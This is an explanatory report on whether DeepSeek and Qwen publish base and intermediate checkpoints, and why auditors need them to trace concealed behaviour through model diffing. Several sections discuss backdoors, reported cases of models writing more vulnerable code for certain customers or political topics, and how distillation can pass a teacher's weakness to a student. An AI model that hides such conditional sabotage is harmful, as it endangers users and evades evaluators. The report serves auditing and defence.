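# Availability of base and intermediate checkpoints in Chinese open-weight model releases

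## What are base and intermediate checkpoints, and why would an auditor want them?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a language model's weights at one point in its training. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output. Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Zhipu let anyone download the weights of many of their leading models. Some publish only the finished chat model, some also publish the base model it was built from, and a few add checkpoints from in between. The difference matters most to outside auditors, who may be researchers, companies or agencies that want to know both what a model does and at what stage of training it began to do it.

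In a guest lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Lambert puts DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM in the first group, and Pythia and OLMo, from the research organisations EleutherAI and Ai2, in the second. A researcher who finds something odd in OLMo can search its training data for the cause. Open-weight models come without that data, so earlier checkpoints are the best record of their training that an outsider can get, apart from the developer's own account.

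### From random weights to a chat model

A language model's weights start as random numbers, so at first it gives roughly equal probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and its output is noise. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the network and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the actual next tokens more probable. The training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, mainly so that the developer doesn't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure. A long run can therefore produce a series of checkpoints, whether or not the developer releases them.

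Mid-training is a late part of pretraining. The training objective stays the same, but the developer selects the text more carefully and often adds code, reasoning and instruction examples. The checkpoint at the end of this stage is usually the one published as the base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. If mid-training included instruction examples, the model may already have some of the habits of a chat model, which makes the name "base" a little misleading. An auditor who wanted to examine the model before it was trained on those examples would need a checkpoint from before mid-training.

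All training after the base model is post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer supplies prompts with example answers and trains the model to imitate them. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL can strengthen behaviour that no one wrote into an example, because it reinforces any answer that scores well. Some developers finish with distillation, which trains the model on the outputs or output probabilities of another model, the teacher. The developer can save a checkpoint at the end of each stage. The last checkpoint is the chat model, a term this report also uses for reasoning and agent models.

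An intermediate checkpoint is any checkpoint saved between the start of pretraining and the finished chat model, other than the published base, such as one from halfway through pretraining or one from after SFT and before RL. An RL-only checkpoint is a model made by applying RL directly to a base model, with no SFT first. If the chat model went from base to SFT to RL, the RL-only checkpoint comes from a separate run on the same base and shows what RL did to the base in that run. A withheld checkpoint is one that the developer trained but has not published.

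### Why look for concealed behaviour

Conditional behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger or context. Much of it is harmless, such as answering French questions in French. Auditors worry about conditional behaviour that users would not expect and ordinary tests would not reveal. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published a study suggesting that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers politically sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese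 Political Bias* (2025), a think tank's brief on that study, raises the possibility of intent in its title. Flawed outputs alone cannot show whether the pattern was intended. A developer could have trained it in on purpose, training for political compliance could have produced bad code as a side effect, or the model could have absorbed the association from its pretraining text. An auditor with the base model could at least test whether the pattern existed before post-training.

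Two US government documents from 2026 show that this worry has reached policy. In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products, which then carry the original's training and behaviour without disclosing where it came from. They recommended a systematic evaluation of Chinese models, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. In the heading of their fifth finding, they alleged that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but they did not identify a particular hidden behaviour there. The second document, a Department of Homeland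 Security order dated 24 July and published on 20 October, requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. Judging by the passages in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department was mainly concerned about data reaching China through DeepSeek's own servers and applications, which does not happen when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own machines. The department wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the critical flaws it cited were in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and it did not show a hidden behaviour in the models. The order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's technology, though Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found it unclear whether that includes models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's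 or trained on their outputs.

The most difficult case for an auditor is a backdoor, a conditional behaviour that someone has planted behind a very specific trigger. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a backdoored model can pass leading safety benchmarks. As evidence that the danger is already real, the article cites the firm Protect AI, which by April 2025 had found more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on the download site Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of backdoors. A scanner can flag dangerous code in a file, but a learned backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers among billions of others. To find one, an auditor has to study the model itself, and having an earlier version for comparison helps a great deal.

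### Three ways to compare two checkpoints

Researchers call such comparison model diffing, after the programmer's tool that lists the lines in which two files differ. The simplest version is subtraction. If two checkpoints have the same architecture, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the auditor can compute

change = chat weights − base weights.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's shows where in the network post-training made its largest changes, and whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few layers. Subtraction needs no prompts, so it works even if a backdoor's trigger is secret. The chat model is the base plus the change, so any difference in behaviour between the two must come from that change. The change is hard to interpret, however, because nothing labels what each number does. Size is also a poor guide to importance, since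 a large change may affect only tone and a small one may carry a backdoor.

A second method compares activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The auditor runs the same text through both checkpoints and, for each token, calculates the difference between their activations at the same layer. This can reveal patterns that the chat model has learned to represent and the base model had not, such as one that becomes active only where the text names a certain country. To find such patterns, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few learned components, or features.

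*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), ranks evidence about features by strength. Reading a property off the activations is near the bottom, since the network may represent a property without using it. Altering the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes is near the top. Shi, Li and colleagues also warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several. A feature that looks new in the chat model might therefore be an old one that the autoencoder has divided differently.

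The third method compares outputs on the same prompts. The auditor can read the answers side by side, or take one answer and compare the probability that each checkpoint gives it:

log *p*(answer | prompt) under the chat model − log *p*(answer | prompt) under the base model.

A positive result means that post-training made that answer more likely. Comparing probabilities is often fairer than comparing generated text, because a base model may ramble in response to a chat-format question even if it has learned the answer. Output comparison is the most direct of the three methods because the auditor ultimately cares about behaviour, but it covers only the prompts the auditor tries. If a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, an auditor who runs 10,000 such prompts has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, of hitting it at least once. Comparing activations has the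 same weakness, since the auditor's input text may never contain the trigger.

### How the gap between checkpoints limits the answer

All three methods compare two checkpoints but don't show how the model changed between them. An auditor can therefore date a change only to the interval between two published checkpoints, so the closer together the checkpoints are, the more precise the date.

Take an imaginary model with five stages and a checkpoint at the end of each: pretraining (1), mid-training (2), SFT (3), RL (4) and distillation (5). Checkpoint 2 is the base model and checkpoint 5 is the chat model. Writing *W* for the weights,

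*W*₅ − *W*₂ = (*W*₃ − *W*₂) + (*W*₄ − *W*₃) + (*W*₅ − *W*₄).

If the developer publishes only the base and the chat model, the auditor can compute the left-hand side but none of the three terms on the right, because any values of *W*₃ and *W*₄ would satisfy the equation. SFT might have introduced a behaviour that RL then removed, and the auditor could not detect either change from the total.

| Public checkpoints | Spans of training that an auditor can tell apart |
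|---|---|
| Two: base and chat (2, 5) | Stages 1–2; stages 3–5 |
| Three: base, SFT and chat (2, 3, 5) | Stages 1–2; stage 3; stages 4–5 |
| All five | Each stage by itself |

Suppose that the chat model writes weaker code for certain customers and the base model does not. An auditor who has both checkpoints can tell that the behavior arose in post-training. If the developer also publishes the SFT checkpoint (checkpoint 3), the auditor can test whether the behavior came from the example answers or from something later. If the developer had published checkpoint 1 instead, the auditor could separate the effects of pretraining from those of mid-training, but that wouldn't help explain a behavior that appeared after both.

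Even all five checkpoints leave wide gaps, because a single stage can be very long. If pretraining ran to 10 trillion tokens, a behaviour present in checkpoint 1 could have come from any part of the run. If the developer also published a copy of the model every 100 billion tokens, the auditor could narrow the behaviour's source to 1% of the run.

The earliest span has a known starting point even if the developer publishes nothing from it, since random weights contain no learned behaviour. However, developers sometimes make a successor by continued pretraining, which means further pretraining a model they had already finished. The successor then starts from the older model and may retain anything that model learned in pretraining or post-training.

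The rule also assumes that the earlier checkpoint is a real ancestor of the later one, though an outsider may have only the developer's word for this. And it assumes that the auditor's tests will reveal any behaviour present in the earlier checkpoint, but they may miss a latent behaviour, which is in the weights but not yet visible in the outputs.

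## Which checkpoints has DeepSeek published?

From 2023 to April 2026, DeepSeek published a base model with most new generations of its main models. It has not announced one for V4.1-Flash, the generation it launched in September 2026. It has published few intermediate checkpoints: some from the pretraining of its first general models, and R1-Zero, an RL-only checkpoint from January 2025.

The dates below from V2.5 onwards come from the release list on DeepSeek's documentation site as it stood on 23 November 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The date for the final V4-Flash comes instead from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

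| Model | Date | Base published? | Other stages published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM (7B, 67B) | Nov 2023 | Yes | Intermediate pretraining checkpoints |
| V2 | May 2024 | Yes | None |
| V2.5 | 5 Sep 2024 | No | None |
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | Yes | None |
| R1-Zero and R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | V3-Base, already public | R1-Zero (RL-only) |
| V3-0324, R1-0528 | Mar and May 2025 | V3-Base, already public | None |
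| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | Yes | None |
| V3.2-Exp, V3.2 | 29 Sep and 1 Dec 2025 | Probably, as V3.2-Exp-Base | None |
| V4 preview (Flash, Pro) | 24 Apr 2026 | Yes, both sizes | None |
| V4-Flash, final | 31 Jul 2026 | No new base | None |
| V4-Pro, final | 13 Aug 2026 | No new base announced | None |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 Sep 2026 | No; scored only | None |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 Oct 2026 | No new base found | None |

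### From DeepSeek LLM to V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek LLM, one of its early models, in two sizes, each as a base and a chat model. It also put intermediate checkpoints from the 2-trillion-token pretraining run in an Amazon storage bucket, where anyone willing to pay the transfer fee could copy them. An auditor can use these checkpoints to narrow a behaviour's origin to part of pretraining. DeepSeek has not released intermediate checkpoints for any later flagship.

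Gaps in the published checkpoints begin with V2. DeepSeek reported scores for two versions of the full-size chat model, one after SFT and one after RL, but offered only the RL version for download. It also built a coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, by continuing training from an intermediate V2 pretraining checkpoint that it did not publish. V2.5 then combined the general chat model with the coding model, both already post-trained, and DeepSeek released it only as a chat model.

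V3-Base, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has the most published descendants. DeepSeek says that V3, R1-Zero, R1, and the updates V3-0324 and R1-0528 all derive from it. An auditor who found the same oddity in all five would have reason to check V3-Base first, but the oddity could also come from other training text the models share. For example, DeepSeek's report on V3 describes fine-tuning the chat model on reasoning examples from an internal R1-type model, which DeepSeek has not published.

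### How DeepSeek made R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek posted its R1 paper in January 2025. A revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. It names the intermediate checkpoints and reports their scores.

R1-Zero came first, and its recipe is short. DeepSeek took V3-Base and applied RL to it with no example answers at all. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and scores each one. The score *r*ᵢ of an answer then becomes an advantage relative to its group:

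*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Simple rules determined the scores, for example by checking whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. On AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 differently.

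1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, kept what was correct and readable, and had people and a language model rewrite it in a conversational style. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand such examples. The result is Dev1.
2. **RL on reasoning.** DeepSeek trained Dev1 with GRPO, adding a reward for staying in one language. The result is Dev2.
3. **A second round of SFT.** DeepSeek sampled answers from the model after RL and kept about 600,000 good reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks, some of them from V3's own fine-tuning data. Then it went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the whole set. The result is Dev3.
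4. **RL on everything.** DeepSeek trained Dev3 for 1,700 steps on reasoning and general prompts. It used reward models of human preference only in the last 400. The result is R1.

| Checkpoint | Starting weights | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | 77.9 | 46.6 | Yes |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | 59.0 | 71.7 | No |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | 74.0 | 72.0 | No |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | 78.1 | 78.1 | No |
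| R1 | Dev3 | 79.8 | 83.3 | Yes |

IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer, such as a word limit. Scores change a good deal between stages (Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but is much worse at mathematics), so the Dev checkpoints would have been useful, but DeepSeek published only their scores. Its R1 release consisted of R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples from step 3. Those six give some idea of the effect of training on these examples, though in other companies' models.

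It is easy to picture R1-Zero as a halfway point between V3-Base and R1. It is a separate branch. No weights passed from R1-Zero to R1, nor from Dev1 or Dev2, because DeepSeek returned to V3-Base in step 3. The path of the weights is shorter than the list of steps suggests:

*W*(R1) − *W*(V3-Base) = [*W*(Dev3) − *W*(V3-Base)] + [*W*(R1) − *W*(Dev3)].

An auditor can compute the total on the left-hand side. Dev3 is the only unpublished checkpoint that would let them split that total into the parts due to SFT and RL, and R1-Zero cannot replace it. R1-Zero does isolate the effect of RL in its own run, so researchers have compared it with V3-Base to study how much of the reasoning was already in the base model.

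However, text from one branch was used to train the other. The training examples for Dev1 drew on R1-Zero's answers, and Dev2 generated most of the examples for Dev3. A behavior that R1-Zero learned in RL could have reached R1 through these examples, and in R1's weights it would look like an effect of SFT.

### V3.1 and V3.2

DeepSeek made V3.1-Base by training V3-Base on about 840 billion more tokens, mainly to lengthen its context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. It published V3.1-Base alongside the V3.1 chat model. V3-Base is therefore also an intermediate checkpoint in the pretraining of V3.1-Base, which is something auditors rarely get from DeepSeek. If V3.1-Base has a behaviour that V3-Base lacks, auditors can look for its source in the additional tokens.

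For V3.2, DeepSeek trained V3.1's base on about 950 billion more tokens to introduce sparse attention, in which each token attends to a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. The V3.2 model card lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base as the parent, and the V4 card gives scores for a "DeepSeek-V3.2-Base". Scores prove only that DeepSeek has a checkpoint, not that it published one, so the table above has "probably". DeepSeek also released V3.2-Speciale, which had heavier reasoning training, but it is a separate finished model rather than an intermediate checkpoint of V3.2.

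### The V4 preview and its unpublished specialists

The V4 preview of 24 April 2026 came in two sizes, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek pretrained both on more than 32 trillion tokens and released four checkpoints under the permissive MIT licence: Flash-Base, Flash, Pro-Base and Pro. The chat models, Flash and Pro, store many of their weights in a less precise number format than the bases, which complicates subtracting the base weights from the chat weights. DeepSeek's V4 collection on Hugging Face held the same four checkpoints on 26 May 2026. Hugging Face counted about 11,900 recent downloads of Flash-Base against 1.72 million of Flash, and the proportional gap was even larger for Pro.

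The process that turns the base model into the chat model has more branches than R1's. DeepSeek describes two stages. It first trained separate expert models, each for one domain, using SFT and then RL with GRPO. (These are different from the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts network, which are blocks inside a single model.) It then combined them into one model by on-policy distillation.

According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, there were more than ten specialists, in domains that included mathematics, coding and agentic tasks. During distillation, the combined model wrote its own answers to training prompts, and DeepSeek adjusted it towards what the relevant specialist would have written. This is called "on-policy" distillation because the student is corrected on text it wrote itself. In ordinary distillation, the student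 imitates answers the teacher wrote, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

DeepSeek's V3.2 had specialists too, but there DeepSeek used them to write training examples. In V4 they act as teachers directly.

DeepSeek published none of the V4 specialists. Ten domains with one checkpoint after SFT and another after RL make 20 intermediate checkpoints, not counting any from the distillation. If V4-Pro wrote weaker code for some customers and Pro-Base did not, the coding specialist would be an obvious candidate for the source. An auditor who had it could test whether it behaved the same way, and could use its SFT checkpoint to test whether the behaviour first appeared during SFT or RL. With only Pro-Base and V4-Pro, the auditor can trace the behaviour only to post-training as a whole, which here covers more than ten training histories.

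### Are the April bases the parents of the final V4 models?

The final version of V4-Flash almost certainly uses the same base model as the preview. DeepSeek announced the final version on 31 July, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) dates the weights on Hugging Face to 30 July. *DeepSeek又更新了，这次梁文锋没放大招* (宋, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports DeepSeek's statement that the model had the same structure and size as the preview and that it had redone only the post-training. The model card, which survives in a copy as crusoeai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, lists no new base model.

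DeepSeek did not explicitly say that it started again from Flash-Base for the final model, so it may have continued from the preview chat model. In either case, Flash-Base is an ancestor of both versions, and an auditor can use it as the earlier checkpoint for each. If DeepSeek did start again from Flash-Base, the preview and final models are siblings, and subtracting one from the other mixes two separate post-training runs.

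The distinction between the preview and the final version matters because they behave so differently. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the model card gives 7.3 for the preview and 54.4 for the final version. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* adds that DeepSeek did not explain how the new fine-tuning differed from the old. The final checkpoint also has an extra module that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, which an auditor would have to exclude before subtracting the base weights.

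The evidence for V4-Pro is thinner. When DeepSeek (2026) launched the final version on 13 August, it described better agent performance and new prices but did not mention a base, downloadable weights or changes to training. The only evidence is indirect and comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which came out in September, again gives scores for V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base. Both bases have exactly the same scores as in the April model card on 13 of the 15 benchmarks the two documents share, and DeepSeek had changed how it ran or marked the other two. DeepSeek was evidently still treating the April checkpoints as the V4 bases after both final models were out, so a second, unannounced Pro-Base is unlikely and the April one is probably the parent of the final V4-Pro. This remains an inference, whereas for Flash there is a statement from DeepSeek.

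### V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek trained a new base for V4.1-Flash from scratch, rather than starting from either April base. It used 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The new base has 552 billion parameters in its main network and a different architecture. Subtracting a V4 base's weights from those of the new base would be meaningless because their weights don't correspond.

DeepSeek has a base checkpoint for V4.1-Flash but appears not to have published it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes a full column of results for "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-Base", including 74.1 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, slightly above V4-Pro-Base. The only model link in the report goes to the chat model, as does the one in the announcement by DeepSeek (2026). AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a copy of the model card, also lists the base model's scores but has no download for it.

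DeepSeek measured how well V4.1-Flash-Base and the two V4 bases predicted text from internal documents and code, and said that such tests are impossible through a model API. Outsiders can run the same kind of test on the V4 bases with their own text, but not on V4.1-Flash-Base.

Checkpoints from earlier in the run would also be useful. DeepSeek held the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, constant for the first 28 trillion tokens, then lowered it until 40 trillion. It extended the context window to a million tokens at the 34-trillion mark. A checkpoint from each of these points would divide pretraining into recognisable phases. Post-training used SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, as with V4, and DeepSeek reported more and better data but no new algorithm. It has announced no checkpoint from any of these stages.

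In October DeepSeek released a second set of chat weights, V4.1-Flash-1017, also under the MIT licence. Brand and Lambert describe the two sets as iterations at the same new size. An auditor can compare them with each other, but without the base weights cannot tell whether a trait they share came from pretraining or post-training.

This may be a delay rather than a change of policy. DeepSeek called V4.1-Flash the smallest model of a new family and promised a V4.1-Pro, which was not among its listed releases on 23 November 2026. In April it had published the base checkpoints for both sizes on the same day.

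## Which base models has Alibaba's Qwen team published, and which has it withheld?

Qwen has published more base models than DeepSeek, but its record is worst for its largest models. In 2024 it published a base model for every size of chat model it released openly. Starting with Qwen3 in April 2025, it has published base versions of most of its small models but has not clearly published one for any flagship.

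Qwen's model names include the parameter count. A single number, as in 32B, indicates a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Two numbers, as in 235B-A22B, indicate a mixture-of-experts model, which in this case has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

The table covers Qwen's general models and leaves out specialised ones such as Qwen3-Coder. The dates for Qwen3 and earlier models come from Qwen's GitHub page for those models. Dates for later models come from a separate Qwen page, as it stood on 21 August 2026.

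| Generation | Date | Chat sizes with a public base | Chat sizes without one | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 6 Jun 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B-A14B, 72B | None | None |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 Sep 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | None | None |
| Qwen3 | 29 Apr 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B | 32B, 235B-A22B | None |
| Qwen3-2507 | 21 Jul to 6 Aug 2025 | 4B, 30B-A3B (the April bases) | 235B-A22B | None |
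| Qwen3-Next | 11 Sep 2025 | None | 80B-A3B | None |
| Qwen3.5 | 16 Feb to 2 Mar 2026 | 2B, 4B, 9B, 35B-A3B | 27B | 0.8B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B |
| Qwen3.6 | 16 and 22 Apr 2026 | None found | None confirmed | 27B, 35B-A3B (probably no base) |
| Qwen3.8 | 12 and 14 Aug 2026 | None found | 27B | 2.4T-A95B (none announced) |

Qwen has also offered some models only as a paid service, including Qwen2.5-Plus, with 271 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Turbo. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark scores for the base models of both, so these exist, but Qwen has withheld them along with the chat weights. Qwen's top line, Qwen-Max, was also closed until August 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B was the first Max-level model with open weights, and the hosted Qwen3.8-Max adds production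 features to it. Qwen3.5-Plus likewise adds production features to the open 397B-A17B model, according to that model's card. An auditor can therefore download the models underlying both services, but not the tools and other features that Alibaba adds.

### The two missing Qwen3 bases

Qwen released Qwen3 in eight sizes but withheld the bases of the two biggest models, 32B and 235B-A22B, according to a correction Lambert added on 4 May to his newsletter article *Qwen 3* (Interconnects, 2025). Qwen's launch post had announced the post-trained models "along with their pre-trained counterparts" and given the 30B-A3B base as an example. This could be read as covering all eight sizes, and Lambert read it that way at first.

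Yang and colleagues report scores on 15 benchmarks for the 235B-A22B and 32B Qwen3 bases, so both models exist. The 235B-A22B base beat DeepSeek's V3-Base on 14 of the benchmarks with about a third of the parameters. The 32B base scored 65.54 on MMLU-Pro, against 55.10 for the Qwen2.5 base of the same size. Outsiders can rerun these tests on V3-Base and the Qwen2.5 32B base, but they can't check the results for the two Qwen3 bases because Qwen hasn't published them.

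Users quickly noticed the gap, and by 12 March 2026 they had opened at least six threads on the Hugging Face page for Qwen3-32B asking for its base. In the longest of these threads, the first user asked whether the omission was an oversight, but no identifiable member of the Qwen team answered. On the page for 235B-A22B, another user asked for both missing bases so that people could reproduce the published scores, check scaling laws (the rules that predict how performance grows with size) and fine-tune the models for work far from mathematics and code, such as novels. The only reply was "Patience, young Padawan", and nothing shows that its writer belonged to the Qwen team.

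A contributor to that thread mentioned a group that had tried to make a substitute by further pretraining the 32B chat model on multilingual text, hoping to remove the style it had learned in fine-tuning. The result may be good enough as a starting point for someone's own chat model, but it doesn't help an auditor tell whether a behaviour came from pretraining or post-training, because it may have kept anything the chat model learned.

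### Updates without bases of their own

In July and August 2025, Qwen updated three of the eight sizes. The April models could switch reasoning on and off, but each update came as two separate models, Instruct without reasoning and Thinking with it. Qwen announced no new base models for these updates. Willison's *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507* describes two downloads for the first update, both the same chat model in different number formats.

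*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that runs each answer through a student, a teacher and the teacher's base. Its experiments use the updated 4B and 30B-A3B models as teachers and treat the April releases Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base as their bases. Outsiders could not use Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher in this method because they don't have those models' bases.

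The updated models probably derive from the April bases they are paired with, but perhaps not directly. Qwen lists "substantial gains in long-tail knowledge coverage" (rarer facts) among the improvements in the Instruct models, and says that all the updated models handle texts of 256,000 tokens better. The April bases saw texts of at most 32,768 tokens in pretraining. Such gains could have come from further pretraining before the new round of post-training. If so, an auditor comparing an April base with an updated chat model would be wrong to attribute every difference to post-training.

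Qwen claims on the Qwen3-Next model card that Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Base outperforms Qwen3-32B-Base at 10% of the training cost, but outsiders can download neither model. In *No base model*, a thread on the model's page, ricardo-rei asked whether the Next base would be released, and two others joined in. As of 12 March 2026, Qwen had not replied.

### Does size decide which models get a base?

Qwen3.5 also came in eight sizes. Brand and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#19)* that some of them came with base models but did not list which. The 2B and 9B bases have official Hugging Face pages, and a user has copied Qwen's model card for the 4B base. The evidence for a 35B-A3B base is a model description by aimodels44 (2026), in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*. The 27B base is missing. In August 2026, users who wanted it complained on Qwen's page for the later Qwen3.8-27B. One user who had said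 the base existed looked for it, found only the 9B base and apologised.

Qwen's base releases track active parameters, the number a model uses per token, more closely than total size. Qwen has published a base for a 35B model but not for a 27B model. In Qwen3, every model with a public base has at most 14 billion active parameters, and the two without one have 22 and 32 billion. In Qwen3.5, the four models with bases have between 2 and 9 billion, and the 27B model, which has no public base, uses all 27 billion. Qwen3-Next is an exception, with 3 billion active parameters and no public base. Qwen has not stated a rule, and a base for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 10 billion active parameters, would be a useful test of this pattern.

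The published Qwen3.5 bases appear to have been trained on at least some text in chat format. Qwen describes the 4B base as "pre-trained only", but says it trained the control tokens that mark the start and end of a chat turn so that others can fine-tune the model more efficiently. A model learns such tokens from text that contains them. On Qwen's page for the 9B base, a user noted that the card also lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", and asked whether the base had seen instruction, tool-use or reasoning examples. That label may be left over from the chat model's card, but the question was still unanswered on 28 July 2026. Without an answer, an auditor who finds a behaviour in the 9B base cannot assume that it came from ordinary web text.

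There is little evidence about which Qwen3.6 base models Qwen has published. BestHub's *Alibaba Unveils Four New Open‑Source Qwen3.6 Models* lists four weight files in Qwen's official collection and identifies none as a base model. The article isn't a careful source, since it also says the 35B model has 350 billion parameters.

Within three days of Qwen3.8-27B's release, users were asking for its base model. One user replied that it was Qwen3.5-27B-Base, but Qwen has not confirmed this. If so, both 27B models descend from the same unpublished checkpoint. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Alibaba's statement that the larger 2.4T model was built from Qwen3.5 and lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. "Built from" may refer only to the architecture, which is how Qwen's GitHub page describes the connection. The page doesn't mention a base for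 the 2.4T model, but it also omits the Qwen3.5 bases, so this is only weak evidence that Qwen hasn't published one.

The decline since Qwen3.5 is partly due to Qwen releasing fewer small models, which are the ones that used to get base versions. On 22 November 2026, users on Qwen's 27B page were still asking for 9B and 35B versions of Qwen3.8.

### How the small Qwen3 models learned from the large ones

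The two Qwen3 models without public base versions, 32B and 235B-A22B, are also the teachers of the other six. Yang and colleagues describe four stages of post-training for these two.

1. **Cold start.** Qwen fine-tuned the base on long worked solutions, mostly from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model.
2. **Reasoning RL.** It applied GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, to 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The 235B-A22B model rose from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024 in 170 training steps.
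3. **Fusion.** It fine-tuned the result on answers with and without reasoning, so that one model could give both.
4. **General RL.** It trained the model on more than 20 kinds of task, using fixed rules, a reward model and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judges.

Qwen scored the 32B model after each of the last three stages, so it had at least two intermediate checkpoints it could have released. These are the scores with reasoning switched on.

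| Qwen3-32B after | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | Tool use (Qwen's own test) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, reasoning RL | 83.8 | 73.0 | 63.3 | No |
| Stage 3, fusion | 81.9 | 78.4 | 70.4 | No |
| Stage 4, general RL | 81.4 | 85.0 | 85.5 | Yes, as the chat model |

The six smaller models skipped all this and went through what Qwen calls strong-to-weak distillation. It has two phases. In the off-policy phase, Qwen fine-tuned the student on answers that the teachers had written, some with reasoning and some without. The second phase was on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek later used for V4. At each token of the student's own answers, training moved its probabilities for the next token towards those of a teacher. The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One common version is

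*D* = Σ *p*(student) × ln[*p*(student) / *p*(teacher)],

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Yang and colleagues don't say which version they used, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that they also leave open how the calculation approximates the full vocabulary.

A small example shows what this can pass on. Suppose that a program can continue with a safe database call or a vulnerable one. The student gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. Then

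*D* = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23,

and training lowers *D* by making the vulnerable call more likely. The teacher would usually have written the safe call itself, so someone who read only its most likely answers would see nothing wrong. The student still learns the teacher's weakness.

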